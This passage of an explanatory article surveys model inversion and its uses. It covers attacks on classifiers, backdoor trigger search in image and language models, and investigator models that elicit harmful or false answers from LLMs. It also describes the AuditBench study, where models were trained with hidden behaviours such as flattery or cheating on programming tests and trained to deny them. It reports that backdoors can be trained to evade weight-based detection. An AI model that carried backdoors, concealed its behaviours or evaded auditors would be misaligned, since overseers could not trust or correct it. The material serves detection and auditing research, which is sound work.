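Gemini is therefore a better judge than the second classifier for attacks on ordinary face classifiers, but it cannot replace people. Wen and colleagues also use language models in place of human judges, and intend the measure only for high-quality reconstructions. Adversarial images can fool multimodal models too. Fort and Whitaker point out that researchers did this to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in 2024. If attackers or researchers began to optimise reconstructions to pass Gemini's test, its answers would become less reliable.

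### How often do such inputs transfer?

Transfer rates vary widely. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested their fooling images on a second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. It gave the same label to 64% of the images made for the photograph classifier and 46% of those made for the digit classifier. Between two different architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the rate was 17% in one direction and 21% in the other. Picking one of the 1,000 classes at random would match the label 0.1% of the time. The researchers also evolved images to raise the average score of three networks, and within 4,000 generations they had images scoring at least 90% for 231 classes.

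Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) report evidence against general transfer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with noise and, without using an image prior, adjusted it until it produced nearly the same internal values as a real image at a chosen layer. When they matched a late layer, the original model recognised the result as well as the real image, but people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. Other models also generally failed to recognise these pictures, even though many had learned the same task.

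Feather and colleagues also found that the pictures other models recognised tended to be the ones people recognised, so transfer was a sign of a real likeness in their data. Ho and colleagues, however, found that pictures transferred even when they showed the wrong person. Differences between the methods could explain some of this. A face generator can produce only faces, and the Plug & Play attack discards patterns that do not survive random cropping, so the remaining patterns may be cues that many face classifiers share. Neither study tested this explanation. For now, a high transfer rate is not enough to tell whether a reconstruction is a likeness or an adversarial example.

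### From reconstructions to a surrogate model

An attacker could also use inversion indirectly, by training a surrogate model on the reconstructions and looking for an input that fools the surrogate. This works only if the reconstructions contain enough information to train a useful surrogate and the input also fools the target.

The first requirement has some support. Ho and colleagues describe an existing measure, the Knowledge Extraction Score, which measures how much reconstructions reveal about the classes by training a surrogate classifier on them. A failed reconstruction may also be useful here, because a surrogate is supposed to copy the target model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The reconstruction misleads someone who wants to know what a person looks like, but it correctly records how the target labels that picture.

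Whether the second requirement is met depends on the models. Earlier work cited by Ho and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer between different architectures if the models learned a similar task from similar data. But the transfer rates of about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and the poor transfer that Feather and colleagues observed, show that an attacker cannot rely on transfer. A low rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try many inputs unnoticed.

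None of these studies goes all the way from reconstructing inputs to fooling the target model, and it is unclear how much inversion would help an attacker do so. An attacker with white-box access can search for adversarial examples directly on the target. One with black-box access can train a surrogate on public pictures labelled by the target, and the strongest inversion attacks already need such pictures for their generators. Reconstructions would help only if they improved the surrogate more than those pictures did for the same number of queries.

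## How do testers use inversion to find a model's weaknesses?

A model's owner, or an auditor working with the owner's permission, can run the same searches as an attacker. Testers usually have white-box access and don't need to recover anyone's data, so they mostly synthesise inputs. A meaningless pattern that the model labels as a face is useless as a reconstruction, but a tester can count it as a fault in the model.

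Testing of this kind is older than the privacy attacks. In *Neural network explanation using inversion*, Saad and Wunsch (2006) inverted networks to extract rules that approximate the networks' decisions, and tried the method on an aerospace problem.

### Pictures of what a classifier has learned

A tester can see what a classifier associates with a class by synthesising an image that raises the score for that class. Researchers call this feature visualisation. In *Inceptionism* (2015), the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka did this for the class "dumbbell". The images contained dumbbells, but with arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it.

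*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which a model always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to study sabotaged models. The report calls such shortcuts "natural Trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like deliberate sabotage. A tester could look for demographic cues in the same way. If every image synthesised for "nurse" showed a woman, the classifier might be relying on sex as well as on uniforms.

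These pictures can mislead, however. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network that behaves normally on photographs but shows a tester whatever its maker chooses. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images that occur during visualisation, and combined the three into a new unit:

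A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 8 and D = 1, the first term is zero and the second is 8, so A responds to the feather. During visualisation E is 0, which removes the second term and leaves A equal to D, so the search for a high score produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give every unit in the last layer of an image classifier a false picture, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A supplier could use the same method to hide a shortcut from a regulator, although the researchers doubt that this will often be a realistic threat.

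Their second test used a network that nobody had manipulated. If a synthesised image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. The researchers scaled the similarity in activation so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Synthesised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

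They also proved that a tester can learn very little about the rest of a function from the inputs with the highest and lowest scores. The toy model that computes 2a + b has its highest score, 9, at (3,3) and its lowest, 0, at (0,0). A model that computes a + 2b has the same extremes. But (3,0) scores 6 in the first model and 3 in the second, so a tester who sees only the extremes cannot tell whether (3,0) scores closer to 9 or to 0. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction of other scores than always guessing the midpoint.

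Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm how it works. If a synthesised picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, testers have reason to photograph some dumbbells on the floor and check whether the classifier still recognises them.

### Searching for a planted trigger

Someone who can alter a model's training data or weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input. A road-sign classifier might work normally until someone puts a small yellow square on a stop sign. Ordinary tests will not reveal the rule unless they happen to include the square.

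Trigger inversion searches for the square. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known version for images, *Neural Cleanse*, in 2019. For each label t, the tester looks for the smallest patch that makes the model answer t for many different clean images x, by minimising the average of

L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m|

Δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in t, and the second penalises large patches. Making a clean model classify every picture as a "speed limit" sign requires a large patch, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

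The tester then compares the patch sizes across labels. Suppose the smallest patches for five labels cover 20, 90, 95, 100 and 105 pixels. The median is 95, and the typical distance from it is 5 pixels. The first label's patch is 75 pixels smaller than the median, so that label probably has a backdoor, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

This works only if the trigger resembles what the search looks for. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) found that *Neural Cleanse* performed well against a simple patch attack but missed more complex ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, point out that such comparisons can also miss a weakly planted trigger, or wrongly flag a clean model because one of its classes has very distinctive natural features.

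The teams in TrojAI tried both trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. Weight analysis was fast but became much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, although it requires heavy computation. But they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

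### Triggers in language models

Testers can't adjust a token slightly, as they can a pixel, because a token is either present or absent. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches in an earlier competition recovered only about 16% of triggers, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

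Words that legitimately affect the answer are another obstacle. Li and colleagues studied language models that classify text, such as film reviews, as positive or negative. In one model, they planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which makes the model classify negative reviews as positive. When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive" on negative reviews, words such as "effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

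Their method therefore ranks each candidate z for a label t by

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

where lower is better. M is the model's average confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in t, after z has been added to the text. C measures whether z shifts the model's internal values in the same direction as genuine examples of t would. "Effective" makes a negative review look more like a real positive one inside the model, so it gets a large penalty. The trigger changes the answer by another route, and with this penalty "seriously" rose to second place. The search keeps the best tokens and extends them one token at a time.

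Li and colleagues tested the search on two sets of ten poisoned copies of Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. It recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in one set and all 30 in the other, but wrongly flagged one of ten clean models as poisoned. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

The researchers then planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent", which resembles a genuine positive opinion, and the method detected none of the ten backdoors. This trigger was less stealthy, because other positive words also activated the backdoor fairly often, and a simple filter that removes out-of-place words caught it.

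Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in models that write free text. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make it repeat some of these examples. It then extracts suspicious phrases and tests whether each one dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because a fragment may also activate the backdoor.

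Khilar reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Some backdoors instead make a model write insecure code, which varies from case to case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the approach found a working trigger in most of the six models with backdoors of this kind. The study also warns that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

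Sampling from a model does not always reveal its memorised examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used free sampling at a single setting. Microsoft's full scanner tries 510 settings, so it might have done better.

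Khilar's own method subtracts the weights of the trusted original model from those of the suspect model, calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the result with the same calculation for several clean models. It does not run the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method found a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar poisoned models while also training them to keep this measure low, the method found no trigger tokens, and the backdoors still worked every time.

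A tester who has the poisoned training data can use another language model to look for backdoor triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B suggest trigger patterns for a text classifier and revise them according to the classifier's responses. They then retrained the classifier on texts that contained the suspected triggers but had the correct labels. This lowered the average success rate of the backdoors from 93% to 14%, and average accuracy on clean text from 92% to 89%. In the worst case, a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%.

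### Finding prompts that produce a chosen answer

Trigger inversion looks for one pattern that works on many inputs. An auditor may instead want a complete prompt that makes a language model give a particular bad answer, such as a false medical claim. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model, the investigator, to write such prompts, so the auditor doesn't need a new search for each answer.

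The researchers first gave the target model ordinary prompts, recorded its answers, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. At this stage, the investigator resembles the backward model that Suhail and colleagues used to recover users' prompts. It learned to write prompts on the right topic, but those prompts did not reliably produce the desired answer.

In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same answer. The training program checks which ones make the answer most probable and trains the investigator to prefer them. The full objective is to maximise

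E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · H(q) − β₂ · H(q, p)

where p is the target model and q is the investigator. The first term rewards prompts that make the target likely to answer y. The second rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts that the target finds improbable as text, such as strings of gibberish. If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator samples from p(x | y), much as image inversion approximates the probability of a picture given its label.

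In practice, some investigators settled on a trivial solution, telling the target to repeat the desired answer. The researchers responded by training in rounds and replacing the reward with

log p(y | x) − λ · log q′(x | y)

where q′ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Suppose λ is 0.5. A "repeat after me" prompt that works 90% of the time, and that earlier investigators wrote half the time, scores about 0.24. A new kind of prompt that works 60% of the time, and that they wrote once in a thousand, scores about 2.9. The next investigator therefore learns the new strategy. Later rounds discovered prompts that open with a summary or the start of a quotation, which the target then continues.

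Li, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for hallucinations by taking common misconceptions from a public collection and searching for prompts that led Llama 3.1 8B to support them. They succeeded for 85% of 3,600 targets with 25 prompts per target, and for 93% with 75. The investigator trained only to predict prompts from answers already reached 82%.

The same small model also judged whether its answers supported the misconception, and the criterion was loose. In one example, the prompt was a first-person story about a vampire bite, and the target's continuation of the story counted as support for the claim that vampires turn people into vampires. The 85% therefore includes cases that a careful reader might not call false claims.

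The researchers also trained investigators to elicit harmful text from Llama 3.1 8B, then tried the investigators' prompts on other models. The last column shows the results of repeating the test for harmful requests with an investigator initially trained on synthetic conversations instead of real ones.

| Model | Exact harmful sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic training |
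|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (target) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as a system prompt | 11% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as a user message | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 26% | 0% |

The prompts transferred well within the Llama family but much less well to other companies' models. Newer models have since replaced all of those. Training the investigator on synthetic data instead of real conversations sharply reduced transfer to GPT-4o and Claude. Real conversations can contain attacks that people wrote, and the investigator may have learned some of them, which could explain the drop.

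### Auditing without a chosen answer

An investigator of this kind needs to know which answer to look for, but an auditor often has to discover the bad behaviour as well as the prompts that reveal it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a test for this situation by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

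An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
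| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The second tool is close to inversion because it has the model generate likely inputs. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When the model had to write users' messages, it generated messages from users who said they worked there. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely identified the behaviour by chatting alone.

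Without the helper model, the first three tools were no better than chat. The agent often failed to use them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion it never tried it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent sometimes guessed wrong even with good evidence. One tool detected that a model was responding to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the hidden behaviour, which was to cheat on programming tests.

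White-box tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but on average they did worse than chat alone with models trained more strongly against confessing. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received this stronger training. The agent's success rate on them averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours from such narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

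### Retraining on inverted images

Once inversion has revealed bad inputs, the owner can use them to train a better model. In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) added a "none of these" class to an image classifier to let it reject unfamiliar pictures. At first this class contained only random noise. After each pass through the training data, they used a generator to invert the classifier and added the resulting images to the extra class for the next pass. The finished classifiers put between 77% and 90% of pictures from other collections into the extra class.

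In *TIE*, Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) refined the method by moving an inverted image to the extra class only if the classifier was unusually uncertain about it. They trained classifiers on six image collections and tested each on the other five. Detection rates ranged from 80% to 99%, compared with 23% to 47% when the extra class contained only noise. Accuracy on familiar images was also slightly higher.

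A second check rejects low-confidence answers to catch unfamiliar images that the extra class misses. The later results show that a confidence threshold often doesn't clearly separate these images from familiar ones, although the earlier study suggested that it might. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of common objects, and tested on TinyImageNet, a more varied collection. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of familiar images, the classifier accepted 67% of the TinyImageNet images that the extra class had missed, even with the best of four confidence measures. Out of 1,000 TinyImageNet images, the extra class would catch 814, and about 124 of the other 186 would pass both checks. The second check worked much better for classifiers trained on handwritten digits or clothing.

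These tests used ordinary pictures from other collections, so they don't show how well the classifiers resist deliberate attacks. The refined method also adds an inverted image to the extra class only if the classifier isn't confident about it, so it would leave out confidently classified counterfeits. A similar extra class did not protect Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's digit classifier from new fooling images.

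### Why an unsuccessful search is not proof of safety

If a model has only a few possible inputs, like the toy model with its sixteen, a tester can check them all. For a language model with 150,000 tokens, trying every three-token trigger at a rate of a million per second would take more than a century, and a trigger can be much longer. Testers therefore search selectively, and may stop at a good candidate and miss a better one. Random tests can show that failures are rare among inputs like those tested, but an attacker chooses a trigger that is unlikely to occur in tests.

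Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor. Most of these proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. Finding the trigger would expose the backdoor, so the proofs imply that an efficient auditor cannot find the trigger either. They may not apply to an attacker who can only poison training data. Kaneko argues that a model can learn a trigger from poisoned data only if an auditor with the weights could also reconstruct it.

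A failed search is still evidence if the tester knows how often the method succeeds. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor and the method never raises false alarms. If the method finds 36 of every 41 backdoors, a model that passes has about a 1.3% chance of having one. If it finds only 22% of them, the chance is still 8%. If an attacker has trained the model to evade that method, as Khilar did, the chance may remain 10% even after the model passes.

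## What goes wrong when a decision tool chooses actions by inverting a model?

Some decision tools invert a model in normal use, without an attacker or tester. The model predicts the result of a plan, and the tool searches for the plan with the best predicted result. The plan is a synthesised input, but the user intends to carry it out, so it has to work in the real world as well as in the model.

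### Sonar settings and power grids

*Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveys the early methods and illustrates them with several uses, including sonar and power grid security. Some find many solutions at once, while others alternate between inverting the network and moving the result back within set limits.

In the sonar problem, a ship lowers a sonar unit to search a region of water. The crew can choose the depth of the unit, but not the wind, the shape of the seabed or the speed of sound in the water. A physics simulation can predict how well each setting will work, but it is slow, so researchers trained a neural network to imitate it. *Real-Time Neural Network Inversion on the SRC-6e Reconfigurable Computer* (Duren, Marks and colleagues, 2007) describes a version with 27 inputs for the settings and conditions, and 1,200 outputs that predict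 the ratio of signal to interference at points in a vertical slice of water. The program usually fixes the inputs that describe the sea and searches over the rest. It sets an impossibly high target for the chosen region, so the search raises the predicted signal there as far as it can. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer and less than two seconds on special hardware.

In *Neural Network Ensonification Emulation*, a dissertation funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Jung (2001) checked the settings from the search by running them through the same network again. This shows whether the search reached its target, but not where the network differs from the simulation or where the simulation differs from the sea.

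Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1997), who worked on power grids, did check their results against a simulation. A grid is secure if it stays stable after a sudden fault, such as the loss of a line. In *Location of Operating Points on the Dynamic Security Border*, they trained a network on 400 simulated states of a test grid with 17 generators. The network used the generators' output and the total demand to predict a stability score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 marking the border between stable and unstable. The tool then searched for the border state nearest to the current one, to warn operators what to avoid. It started from random points around the current state, followed the gradient to the border, and moved along the border towards the current state.

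On ordinary test cases, the network's typical error was about 0.1. But when the researchers simulated 94 states that the search had found, they discovered that the network had misclassified 25.6% of them. They added the misclassified states to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the test with new cases. The network still misclassified 12.3% after three rounds of retraining, and about 1.3% after the fourth.

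The search had led to states that the training data covered poorly. Because the search targeted a score of 0.5, the network's scores for those states could be too high or too low. A search for the highest score tends to select states that the network scores too high.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a tool compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. Each plan has about a 2% chance of looking worth more than 20, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 does. The tool picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is about 25 on average, even though the plan is worth 0. If the plan costs 10 to carry out, the tool recommends it with a predicted profit of about 15, but the user loses 10.

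Searching more plans makes this worse. The highest prediction averages about 15 with ten plans, 32 with a thousand and 49 with a million. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation a "selection tax". They show that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N plans whose errors average zero and have typical size σ. In the example with 100 plans, that limit is 43.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In one of their examples, the estimates of three options have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At 3 apart, it is only 0.07. These figures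 come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the original paper understate the problem.

The errors also make the search more likely to choose unfamiliar plans, because a model's errors are usually largest far from its training data. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 for 50 of the worthless plans and 20 for the other 50, the plan with the highest prediction almost always comes from the second group. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes this effect in engineering, where the search tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the data because the prediction error there happens to be favourable.

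A tool that adjusts the input by gradient ascent can do more damage than one that picks from a list, because it can construct plans that nobody would have proposed. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, searched for pictures of handwritten digits with the thickest strokes. Direct search on the predictive model filled in pixels outside the digit until the picture no longer showed a digit. The model still gave the picture a high score, as with a Type I adversarial example.

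High average accuracy does not prevent this. A model can predict 999 plans almost perfectly but overrate a thousandth, the worst, so badly that the tool chooses it. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises proofs that the difficulty is sometimes unavoidable. For some families of functions, a model can learn almost all the values from examples, and the minimum is easy to find by querying the function itself. But no method can reliably find a good solution from a reasonable number of random examples, because they rarely reveal the details that determine where the minimum is.

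### How designers restrain the search

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each prediction towards what is normal for plans of its kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the true values of such plans follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a prediction v has an error with standard deviation σ, the adjusted value is

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (v − m)

Suppose m is 0 and τ is 10. A prediction of 25 with an error of 20 falls to 5, while a prediction of 15 with an error of 5 falls only to 12. The tool now ranks the second plan higher. In the example of the 100 worthless plans, τ is 0, so every prediction falls to 0. The adjustment depends on accurate estimates of τ and σ, which are least certain for unfamiliar plans.

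Most other remedies limit where the search can go or how much it can gain there. They belong to offline model-based optimisation, which looks for good designs using only past results. One approach is to maximise

f(x) − k · s(x), subject to d(x) ≤ t

where f(x) is the predicted result, s(x) is its uncertainty and d(x) is the distance from known designs. The constants k and t set how cautious the tool is.

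The glider-wing study limits d by rejecting any wing whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed threshold. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes other tools that use a diffusion model to pull candidates back towards the data. Both kinds of limit can also exclude a plan that is unusual because it is better than anything people have tried.

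To estimate s, designers often train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models tend to agree near the data and disagree more further from it. But they can also share a mistake, in which case they disagree little and the penalty is small even though the prediction is wrong.

Conservative objective models (COMs) build the caution into training. The training program runs a search on the unfinished model, then lowers its predictions for the designs the search found while keeping its predictions for known designs accurate. A later search therefore has less to gain from moving away from the known designs. Ma and Zhao found that caution of this general kind does not guarantee safety. They trained models to predict a low estimate that the true result should usually exceed. Two models trained in the same way on the same task behaved differently, and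 one failed to meet its intended guarantee in 30% of selections from 100 candidates.

Kumar and Levine's inversion networks replace the search over designs with a generator g, which takes a score y and a list of random numbers z and produces one of the many designs with roughly that score. Training gives more weight to high-scoring examples, and a second network penalises designs that do not look like real ones with the requested score.

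The tool can then ask for a score higher than any in the data. To avoid asking for too much, it also trains an ordinary predictive model f and looks for the y and z that maximise

f(g(y, z)), subject to |y − f(g(y, z))| ≤ ε

while keeping z within its usual range. If the tool asks for 30 and f predicts 29 for the resulting design, the two models agree and the design is a candidate. If it asks for 50 and f predicts 22, the request has probably gone too far beyond the data. Both models learn from the same records, so agreement does not prove that the design is good.

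In one test, Kumar and Levine trained their method only on faces older than 15, then used it to generate the youngest possible face. People judged the results to be 13.6 years old on average. When the training faces were all older than 25, the average was 26.2, so the method did not reliably produce faces younger than those in its training data.

### Do the remedies work?

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark for offline optimisation. Two tasks are to design the bodies of simulated robots, Ant and D'Kitty. One is to find materials that superconduct at high temperatures, and the other two are to find DNA sequences, of 8 and 10 letters, that bind strongly to a protein. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table shows the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst design and 1 is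 the best in a larger data set, of which the methods saw only part.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design already in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient ascent on one model | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest of several predictions | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
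| Inversion networks | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 | 14.0 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Learning to rank | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

On the Ant task, gradient ascent produced a worse result than the best design already known. Using the lowest of several predictions barely helped, while COMs and inversion networks largely solved the problem. But plain gradient ascent beat both COMs and inversion networks on the superconductor and DNA tasks, and it ranked above inversion networks overall. A designer cannot tell whether a remedy will help with a new problem just by knowing which remedy it is.

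Learning to rank, which came second overall, trains the model to order designs correctly instead of predicting their scores. This fits Ma and Zhao's proof that a model's choices are always nearly optimal if and only if it never reverses the order of two clearly different options. Qian and colleagues' own method arranges known designs into sequences that gradually improve, then trains a diffusion model to continue them.

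The benchmark is easier than many real decisions because it tests all 128 designs and counts only the best. A commander or doctor who follows a single recommendation cannot try 128 options and keep the best result.

Ma and Zhao propose using the model to generate plans but drawing conclusions only from real tests. They studied choices among settings and designs for machine-learning models, where they knew the true result of every option. In one case, a tool that relied on an unchecked, biased model predicted a score of 0.43 but achieved 0.34. Testing random options might not have exposed such a model. Two models built the same way each overrated about a quarter of all options, but when they were used to choose from 1,000 options, one never led to an overrated choice and the other always did.

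They therefore recommend testing the tool by repeating its whole procedure. The tester draws a set of options, lets the model choose one, tests only that choice, and starts again with a new set. About 300 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. This result applies only to that model under those conditions, so the tester has to repeat the procedure after retraining. This testing can be worthwhile, since in one experiment a model's suggestions cut the real tests needed to find a good option from 204 to 94. The engineers who simulated their grid states and retrained on the errors used much the same remedy in 1997.

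### Advice on what to change

A person whom a bank refuses a loan may ask what would have to change for approval. Counterfactual advice answers by inverting the bank's model. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines the best answer as the altered record x′ that solves

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

where x is the person's real record and h is the model's decision. The cost takes the place of the prior in the general objective. The grid tool's search for the nearest point on the stability border has the same form.

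Suppose a bank's model adds half a point for every $1,000 of income and 10 points for having a savings account, and approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant who earns $44,000 and has no account scores 22. They could reach 30 by earning $16,000 more, or 32 by opening an account. The tool recommends opening an account because it costs almost nothing.

This advice is correct about the model, but opening an account does not make anyone better able to repay. In the bank's records, 90% of account holders repaid their loans, compared with 70% of other borrowers, perhaps because careful people tend to open accounts. If enough of the other borrowers open accounts to make up half of all account holders, the repayment rate among account holders falls to 80%. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) links this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once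 people aim for it. The bank then has to change its model, and the old advice may no longer work for people who followed it.

Unlike the optimiser's curse, confounding can mislead a decision tool even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose a hospital gives a strong drug mainly to its sickest patients, and 20% of those who receive it die, compared with 5% of the others. A model without data on how sick patients were correctly predicts more deaths among those on the drug. A tool that searches for the treatment with the lowest predicted risk will recommend withholding the drug, even if it saves lives. Restricting the search to cases similar to those in the data does not help, because the records include many patients with and without the drug. More records of the same kind do not help either.

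The sonar and grid networks largely avoided this problem because they learned from simulations in which changing an input caused the result to change. A tool trained on records of past decisions needs causal knowledge from elsewhere, such as a randomised trial. It also has to account for side effects. If the loan applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, their rent may rise too. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore argues for recommending actions, with their consequences, instead of just describing a different record that the model would accept.

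Even advice based on the right causes can fail if hidden circumstances, such as a person's health or job security, change before they apply again. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that existing methods overlook this because they imagine changing the original application while everything else about the person stays fixed. Their own method can predict the effects of following advice from ordinary records alone, but only by assuming how stable these circumstances are. If a bank has records of the same people before and after they followed the advice, the method can estimate that stability instead.

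## Can a model be protected against inversion without making it less useful or easier to fool?

A model's owner can defend against inversion by giving outsiders less information, for example by hiding confidence scores or limiting queries, but these measures stop working once an attacker has the weights. The owner can also train the model so that an attacker can recover less from it, and this has to work even against someone with the weights. In recent tests, each training change reduced accuracy, made the model easier to fool, or lost much of its effect when the attacker changed a few settings.

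### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A service that returns only its final answer gives an attacker no confidence score to raise. But a doctor using it, for example, can't see whether the model was 51% or 99% sure. Hiding the scores also doesn't protect against attacks that need only labels. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues on a classifier that recognises 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 73% of the time. When they replaced 5% of the classifier's answers with random wrong names, the attack still succeeded 71% of the time, so the wrong answers added almost no privacy.

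Such an attack needs thousands of queries, so limiting them slows it down. Wang and Luan also describe systems that try to detect inversion-like queries while the model is in use. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*. A strict limit would also hinder a hospital with thousands of scans to process.

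### Changing how the model learns

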